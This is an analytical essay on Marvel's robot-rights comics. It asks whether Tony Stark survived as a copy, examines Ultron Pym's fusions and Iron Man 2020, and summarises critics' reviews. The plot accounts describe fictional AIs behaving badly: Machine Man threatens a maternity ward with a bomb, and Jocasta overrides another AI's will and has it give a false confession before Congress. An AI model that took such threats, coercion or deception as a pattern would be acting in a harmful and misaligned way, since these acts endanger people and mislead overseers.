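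It is fairly clear that Pym was dead and only a simulation remained, although later writers found a way to bring him back. The victims' fate is harder to explain. The two accounts are consistent if the ray healed their bodies, separating flesh from metal and leaving people who looked and behaved as they had before. But if their human minds had already died, whoever woke up in those bodies was a copy, and so was Wonder Man, who had gone through the same process. Neither Marvel nor the blogger draws that conclusion, and the blogger treats the cure simply as good news. The issue seems to present the victims as saved and the fusion as fatal. Both can be true only if a simulation of a person counts as that person, which would mean that Pym wasn't dead either.

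Hardly anyone mentions the robots that went into these fusions. Marvel describes the victims only as humans, an odd omission in a series about robot rights.

At the end, Ultron is horrified to learn that Pym is only a simulation, as though a simulated man were worth nothing. Yet Ultron's own mind began as a record of Pym's brain patterns, and he has never doubted that he is real. He then surrenders to keep the simulation, because after fifty years of trying to destroy his maker, he can't bear to lose even an imitation of him.

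### Is Tony Stark dead?

Tony had told Congress that he might be an AI, but his confession in issue 19 is much stronger. On the day the issue came out, Bleeding Cool's *The Death of Tony Stark at the Hands Of Captain Marvel* (2019) drew the obvious conclusion that the real Tony died in his fight with Captain Marvel in 2016, that nobody reversed his death, and that the hero of the series has been a machine copy. TV Tropes, a fan-written site, lists him under "Dead All Along".

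This argument has a gap. Everyone agrees that Tony's mind came from a record, but this implies that Tony is dead only if a mind restored from a record belongs to somebody new. A discovery about what Tony is made of can't show that. The word "simulation" makes this gap easy to miss because it already suggests a fake.

The best argument that Tony is dead starts from the problem of duplicates. Two claimants to his mind were in the room at the hearing, so the man in the witness chair needs some further claim to be Tony. His body may not supply it, since TV Tropes describes it as a bio-engineered clone that received a digitized copy of Tony's consciousness. Later that day, he destroyed the AI in his armor with a pulse and didn't think that he had killed himself. This strengthens the argument, because if a copy of Tony is someone else, then the man who fired the pulse is also someone else.

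The other side can reasonably answer that the restored Tony and the program both continue the original, as two channels continue a river that divides. People often keep the river's old name for the larger channel, and the restored Tony has the better claim to Tony's name because he went back to Tony's friends, work and mother, and the program didn't. On this view, destroying the program was a terrible thing to do to a being who shared his past, but it wasn't suicide. As for "simulation", a simulated calculator gives real answers, even though a simulated storm gets no one wet. If thinking and remembering are like doing sums, a simulated mind is a mind. Anyone who considers Tony dead because he was restored from a record should probably say the same of Rhodes, who returned by a similar process.

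If Tony's body is a clone, the case that he died seems stronger, because only the pattern connects him to the man who fell, and that pattern was never his alone. If his own body rebooted itself in a coma, as described on Marvel Database, he is closer to a patient who recovered with his memories restored and would not be declared dead. Whether he died therefore depends much more on where the body came from than on the revelation in issue 19.

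If fusion kills the human half, Tony could have died under Avengers Mansion in issue 16, when the beam merged him with his armor. The story doesn't seem to address this possibility, and only his claim that he was a simulation all along rules it out.

Even if Tony really is dead, whoever is now flying the armor may well be a person. Bleeding Cool explains that the company passes to Arno because Tony is dead and his AI version has no official rights, but these are separate reasons for losing it. A new being with full legal rights still wouldn't inherit Tony's shares merely by resembling him. If he truly were Tony, a law that denied rights to AIs could still strip him of everything. Winning robot rights would therefore protect him from such a law, but it wouldn't establish that he is Tony.

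Tony doesn't reason about any of this. He leaves the Avengers, who have arrived too late to help, and ends up drinking in a Manhattan bar, a serious lapse for a recovering alcoholic. Perhaps he thinks that if he isn't Tony Stark, he doesn't have to maintain Tony's sobriety.

### Reviews of issues 15 to 19

Reviewers liked the hearing best. Comic Watch's reviewer called issue 15 an absolute favorite and gave the writing 10 out of 10. Comics: The Gathering had found the series' philosophy tepid in earlier issues, but thought it now had "real intellectual teeth" because the question had become personal to Tony. The same reviewer found the scratchy art hard to look at. Black Nerd Problems also enjoyed the debate but gave the issue only 6.

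Issue 16 was more divisive. Its six critic scores on Comic Book Roundup averaged 7.2, ranging from 9.2 at Comic Watch and 9 at Henchman-4-Hire down to 4.5 at Multiversity Comics, which thought the storyline was "off to a shaky start". One Comic Book Roundup reader complained that Janet was now calling the creature Hank, when in earlier comics she had seen it as Ultron wearing her dead ex-husband's face. By issue 18, another reader was pleased that the story had returned to Ultron pretending to be a man. Most of the critics quoted on Comic Book Roundup liked the finale. One called it "incredible", though another found it a little rushed.

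Reviewers disagreed just as much about the whole storyline. Nerdiest Kid You Know gave it 10 out of 10, but warned that Slott packs in so many events that readers need to read the entire arc to follow it. Plowright, reviewing the paperback for Slings & Arrows, liked the hearing and found the merged beings "thoroughly creepy", but complained of "muddled ideas", endless posturing by Stark and Ultron, and "slapdash, rushed looking art". He thought Arno's subplot was far more interesting than the main fight.

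The complaint about the art is harsh on Medina's issue but understandable, since the lead artist changed with every chapter and most had to match the look Schiti had set. Plowright is mostly right about the ideas. The hearing raises a clear question about who counts as a person, but the next three issues overshadow it with a kidnapping, an army and a journey through the bloodstream. When the question returns in the finale, Slott and Gage base their answer entirely on the word "simulation" and never say whether a simulation can feel anything.

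## The robot uprising in Iron Man 2020, and later stories (2020 to 2026)

After Tony's confession at the end of "The Ultron Agenda", his brother Arno argues that the real Tony Stark is dead and that a copy has no legal claim to anything in the Stark name. On that basis, Arno takes the company, the fortune, the house and the title of Iron Man, according to TV Tropes' *Iron Man 2020 (Event)*. Arno had already had a good opportunity to prepare. During the eScape disaster, Sunset Bain offered to help Tony but needed access to the inner workings of his virtual world, and according to Marvel (2020), this let Arno look around as much as he wanted. Stark Unlimited now becomes a division of Bain's company, Baintronics.

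Arno holds that a copy of Tony isn't Tony, yet he has brought back his dead parents, Howard and Maria Stark, from back-ups and eats breakfast with them as if they had never died. If these copies are his parents, then the copy of Tony is Tony, and Arno has robbed his brother. He also won't let them go outside. TV Tropes explains that they have inherited his illness because he had to base their bodies on his own DNA, while Comics: The Gathering suggests he is taking revenge for his own shut-in childhood.

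Slott and Gage wrote the six issues of *Iron Man 2020*, and Pete Woods drew them. The series ran from 15 January to 26 August 2020, alongside twelve issues of spin-offs. It was due to end in June, but the main comics distributor stopped shipping new titles for two months during the pandemic, according to Fandom's *Iron Man 2020 (Event)*.

### The crackdown and the maternity ward

The robot uprising that Marvel advertised in 2019 takes place in Iron Man 2020. In issue 1, robots calling themselves the A.I. Army hold a building-site operator at gunpoint while they free the construction robots. Arno shoots the head off their spokesman mid-speech, then blasts the elevator carrying the rest away. A worker tells a reporter that the robots are replaceable. Later, officers raid the Uncanny Valley, the robots' bar, shouting "Show me your papers! Who owns you?"

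At Stark Unlimited, Andy Bhang and Dr. Shapiro, a talking cat, remind Bain that she promised them access to Jocasta. Bain replies that Jocasta is the property of Baintronics, although Jocasta went there voluntarily to get a more human body. Bain then pulls off Dr. Shapiro's collar, and he behaves like any other cat. She takes this as proof that the scientist was only an AI in the collar, and she mocks Bhang for being friends with it. But this shows only where Dr. Shapiro's mind was, and Bhang could reasonably remain friends with it.

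To goad the robots into a mistake, Arno and Bain buy a robotics company and blow up its factory on camera while it is producing new AIs. Two days later, a huge bomb appears at the entrance to a hospital. Machine Man announces that everyone may leave except those in the maternity ward, threatening to kill newborns in retaliation for the destruction of new robots.

Machine Man has a real grievance, because if the AIs in the factory were conscious, Arno killed newborn beings on television. But the babies in the ward had no part in that. Machine Man starts a two-minute countdown and makes Arno choose between removing the bomb and capturing him. He may have expected Arno to save the babies, but he still risked their lives. Arno flies the bomb into orbit, where it explodes.

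The police have sent a small robot to defuse the bomb. It admits to Machine Man that it doesn't want to do this work, and he tells it that it can quit. Their conversation is a better argument for his cause than the bomb, because apparently nobody had asked the robot what it wanted.

He takes it up in the hospital elevator to the Thirteenth Floor, a refuge made of solid light. Many buildings skip the number thirteen out of superstition, so humans don't look for a floor there. Tony built the refuge. He now calls himself Mark One and wears a reconstruction of his first armor. He tells the crowd that he is only an echo of Tony Stark and "one-hundred percent A.I." He has joined the machines after losing his legal standing as a man. Machine Man, the movement's founder, is now his field general.

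The script of issue 1, which Marvel released with a digital edition, explains why readers warm to these robots. According to Fandom, Arno is meant to feel like the most off-putting and alien character, because he doesn't understand people, while the robots are meant to be "mega-expressive". Woods seems to have achieved this. Tucker (2020), in *'Iron Man 2020' Issue #4*, a review for the site But Why Tho?, thought Arno looked awkward inside the armor and found him uncomfortable to watch. AIPT predicted that readers would side with the robots.

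It's an effective trick but a weak argument, since an artist can make a machine look sad even if it has no feelings. It is also a little unfair to Arno, who spent most of his life in a sickbed and had few chances to learn about people. The Awesome Android probably needs an argument more than the other robots do, because his head is a gray slab that can't show emotion the way a face can.

### Arno's reason, and whether it was true

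Arno believes that the Extinction Entity, an alien machine the size of a planet, will reach Earth in 2020, take over its AIs and use them to consume humanity. The idea began with Recorder 451, a rogue alien robot that altered Arno before birth and, according to Marvel, implanted the notion that he was born to save the planet. Arno also suspects that the robots are rebelling because they unconsciously sense the Entity coming.

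The A.I. Army frees robots with a device called an Un-Inhibitor, which overrides any outside control of a robot's will. In issue 2, Arno captures an Un-Inhibitor and reverse-engineers it to make a "submission code" that forces any robot to obey, which he plans to broadcast worldwide. When Tony attacks Bain Tower to stop him, Arno explains that he only wants to unite humans and robots against the Entity, and that the code is the easiest way to do it. Comic Crusaders' *IRON MAN 2020 #3 (OF 6)* reports that Tony argues the Entity isn't a real threat. Tony then wrecks the transmitter.

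If the Entity were real, Arno could argue that there is no time to win the robots over, and that their loyalty wouldn't matter anyway if the Entity can seize their minds. But then the robots would need protection from being seized, and the Un-Inhibitor looks like it could provide that. Arno had one and turned it into a better tool for controlling them.

In issue 4, Arno decides that people are harder to manage than robots and sets out to control them as well. This is consistent with his plan for robots, since a danger great enough to justify enslaving one kind of thinking being would seem to justify enslaving the other. Bain, who had been content with the plan as long as it applied only to robots, objects. Arno then reveals that she is an AI duplicate he had secretly swapped for the real Sunset Bain.

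When the series began, Marvel's *How 'Iron Man 2020' #1 Might Pave the Way for a Robo-Apocalypse* said that Arno "may be correct" about the threat, though he was trampling on the rights of sentient beings. The Entity appears at the end of issue 5, while Arno and Tony are fighting aboard a space station. In issue 6, Tony admits that his brother was right, wraps him in his own new armor and summons Earth's heroes. Arno lets the Entity absorb him, and it explodes.

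All of this was a simulation that Friday, Tony's old AI assistant, was running in eScape to give Arno a happy ending. The armor had put him there. The Entity was a delusion caused by his illness, which would have killed him within a year. The armor now serves as his life support.

Arno was wrong about the facts. The twist also lets Slott and Gage avoid saying what anyone would have been justified in doing to the robots if he had been right. It doesn't fit neatly with Recorder 451's role, because a belief planted before birth isn't a symptom of a later relapse, though the illness could have turned an old idea into visions.

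TV Tropes defends what Tony does to Arno on the grounds that there was no time to talk him out of his belief and that it was a kind way to treat a dying man. Arno was about to take control of every human mind, so some force was plainly justified. It is less clear that Tony had to let him die believing a lie. Machine Man had once called eScape's computer-run characters slaves, but nobody seems to ask whether the heroes in Arno's happy ending are the same kind of being.

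### The answer about Tony

Issue 3 ends with Arno blasting Tony off the top of Bain Tower. As Tony falls, Friday pulls his mind out of his body and onto the Thirteenth Floor, where she tries to convince him that he isn't a duplicate. He resists until holograms of himself from different times in his life surround him. One of them is Tony from his drinking days, according to Monkeys Fighting Robots' *IRON MAN 2020 #4 Builds Towards Greatness*. The holograms merge into him, and he accepts that he has always been Tony Stark.

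Friday offers an explanation, but one reader on Comic Book Roundup was confused about how the earlier fake Tonys fitted into it. The vision is what changes his mind, though, and it only confirms that he has Tony's memories, which nobody had denied. The Tony program that he burned out with a pulse in issue 15 of the earlier series could presumably have had the same experience. Readers who think memory makes him Tony will be satisfied, but they never had a reason to think he was dead. The series therefore presents its answer with little argument.

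The question also applies to Friday, since Jocasta had refused to accept a back-up as the same Friday. In its blurb for issue 4, Marvel promises the return of a character whom readers thought "absolutely, certifiably dead", presumably Friday, and asks how this is possible. If she came from a back-up, whether she is the same Friday depends on the same question as whether Tony is the same Tony.

In issue 5, Tony's friends put his body in a pod that replaces its artificial cells, then load his mind back in. The pod uses DNA that Pepper Potts, who fights in armor as Rescue, has collected from his parents. The blurb for Marvel's *Iron Man 2020 (2020) #5* (2020) includes the question of whether this is the real Tony, followed by the line "There's no time to explain, human."

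The pod solves less than it appears to. Brothers inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, so unless the pod also has a record of Tony's own DNA, it could just as easily use his parents' DNA to produce a brother of his. His mind has also left a body and entered one again, so anyone who worried about the first transfer could have the same worry about this one. The repair may matter most to Amanda Armstrong, his birth mother, who had doubted him because none of his cells came from her.

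It also undercuts issue 4. If Tony was always Tony, whatever his body was made of, he didn't need human cells. He could have been both Tony Stark and an artificial intelligence, which would have challenged the view that robots can't be persons. Instead, the leader of the robots recovers by becoming human again. Slings & Arrows' *Iron Man 2020* called this "rather a cheap ending" to the problem.

James Rhodes, who came back from the dead by the same process, offers a better hint. According to TV Tropes, he learns that his terror of wearing armor, which had looked like trauma, was a flaw in how the process restored him. So he isn't an exact match for the man who died, yet all his friends still treat him as Rhodes. Apparently a person can survive being copied with some errors. Tony warns, however, that the process works less well each time.

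### What became of Jocasta and the robots' cause

Arno tests the submission code on Jocasta, who becomes completely obedient in her new body. Arno uses her to lure Machine Man to a Baintronics factory, where rebuilt versions of his predecessors attack him. Machine Man escapes with only her head, and Bhang removes the code. By issue 5 she is fighting beside Machine Man, and Tucker's *'Iron Man 2020', Issue #5* (2020) notes her silver color among the rebels, so she seems to be metal again. The story seems to have dropped her wish for human organs.

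Jocasta then uses the code herself, uploading it into the duplicate Bain to make her confess before Congress to the company's crimes. Jocasta also makes her claim that she tricked Tony into thinking he was an AI and that she controlled the A.I. Army all along. The revolution ends with this confession.

Jocasta's revenge is satisfying because Bain had treated her as property. But Jocasta was a robot ethicist, and she has taken away another AI's will with the weapon that took away her own. The testimony is also false about what matters most to the robots, which is why they rebelled. They rebelled because humans owned them and blew them up, but the official story is now that a crooked executive put them up to it. That clears Tony's name and saves Machine Man from answering for the hospital, but it also gives Congress an excuse to forget the robots' demands. No law recognizing robots as persons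 seems to follow.

### The critics, and the missing Ultron

AIPT's *Iron Man 2020* review of the collected edition enjoyed the book as an adventure and found the finale "truly satisfying". Its complaint was that robot rights weren't really the subject, and that the "flashes of headier discussion" in the first issue soon gave way to gags. It also pointed out that Ultron, Tony's main recent enemy, "isn't even mentioned". (The review credits Brian Michael Bendis with bringing Arno into Marvel's main continuity, but that was Kieron Gillen, as Slings & Arrows correctly has it.)

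The complaint about Ultron is fair. Ultron Pym's experiments showed that a human mind could live on in a machine only as a simulation. Tony spends half of this series believing that he is a simulation himself, yet no one mentions that discovery. The closest anyone comes to Ultron Pym's idea is when Arno imagines merging with the Entity to save the world.

Comics: The Gathering's reviewer liked the first issue better than the earlier series because simple ideas about AI now drove the explosions. The reviewer guessed that the two sides would have to join forces against the Entity and learn from each other, which they do inside Arno's simulation. Comic Crusaders' reviewer wanted to see individual robots fighting in the streets, but their appearances felt like cameos. Tucker had loved the rest of the event but was left "feeling cold" by the ending (*'Iron Man 2020,' Issue #6*, 2020).

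### What later comics kept

Tony gives Bhang the headquarters, with Bhang's logo on it. In the next *Iron Man* series, which writer Christopher Cantwell and artist CAFU began in September 2020, he sells his remaining stock for $65 billion and moves to New York to live with less technology. Marvel's *7 Major Takeaways from 'Iron Man' #1* (2020) adds that Janet breaks up with him because their relationship never recovered from the events of 2020. Nothing in the article's list concerns robot rights or whether he is really Tony.

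The company later passes to Feilong, an industrialist who hates mutants, according to Comic Watch's *Invincible Iron Man #4*. Jocasta's rules for the treatment of robots depended on the owner's goodwill, so the robots' prospects under Feilong look poor. By 2026 Tony has a company again. Penguin Random House's *Iron Man Vol 2*, the publisher's blurb for issues 7 to 11 of that year's series, mentions old enemies and trouble in his love life but not thinking machines.

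Ultron Pym lasted longer. In *Ant-Man* (2022), he is a prisoner in an enchanted metal case and gets himself freed by using Pym's ability to talk to insects. Pym then seems to separate himself from Ultron. In *Avengers Inc.* (2023), he realizes the two are still mentally connected and that Ultron has been quietly steering him. Janet and an ally appear to drive Ultron out, and Pym withdraws to a microscopic world to make amends.

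The 2025 Marvel article that recounts all this also says that the humans in Ultron's fusions are dead and only simulations of them remain, yet it calls the freed man Hank without comment. Either the discovery in issue 19 was wrong about Pym, or the freed man is a simulation that everybody accepted as Pym. The second possibility would be the boldest answer to the copy question in any of these comics, but the article doesn't mention it.

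The idea of fusing humans with machines returned after the separation. In *West Coast Avengers* (2024), one Ultron is a hero while another runs a cult that tells converts they can "join the singularity" by becoming cyborgs. A blurb reprinted on Fandom calls it the Church of Ultron. The converts volunteer, unlike the victims under Avengers Mansion, so the most obvious objection to what Ultron Pym did doesn't apply here. But their consent means little if the process is the same and nobody has told them that it killed the human half.

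Scholars and AI ethicists don't seem to have written about the series.
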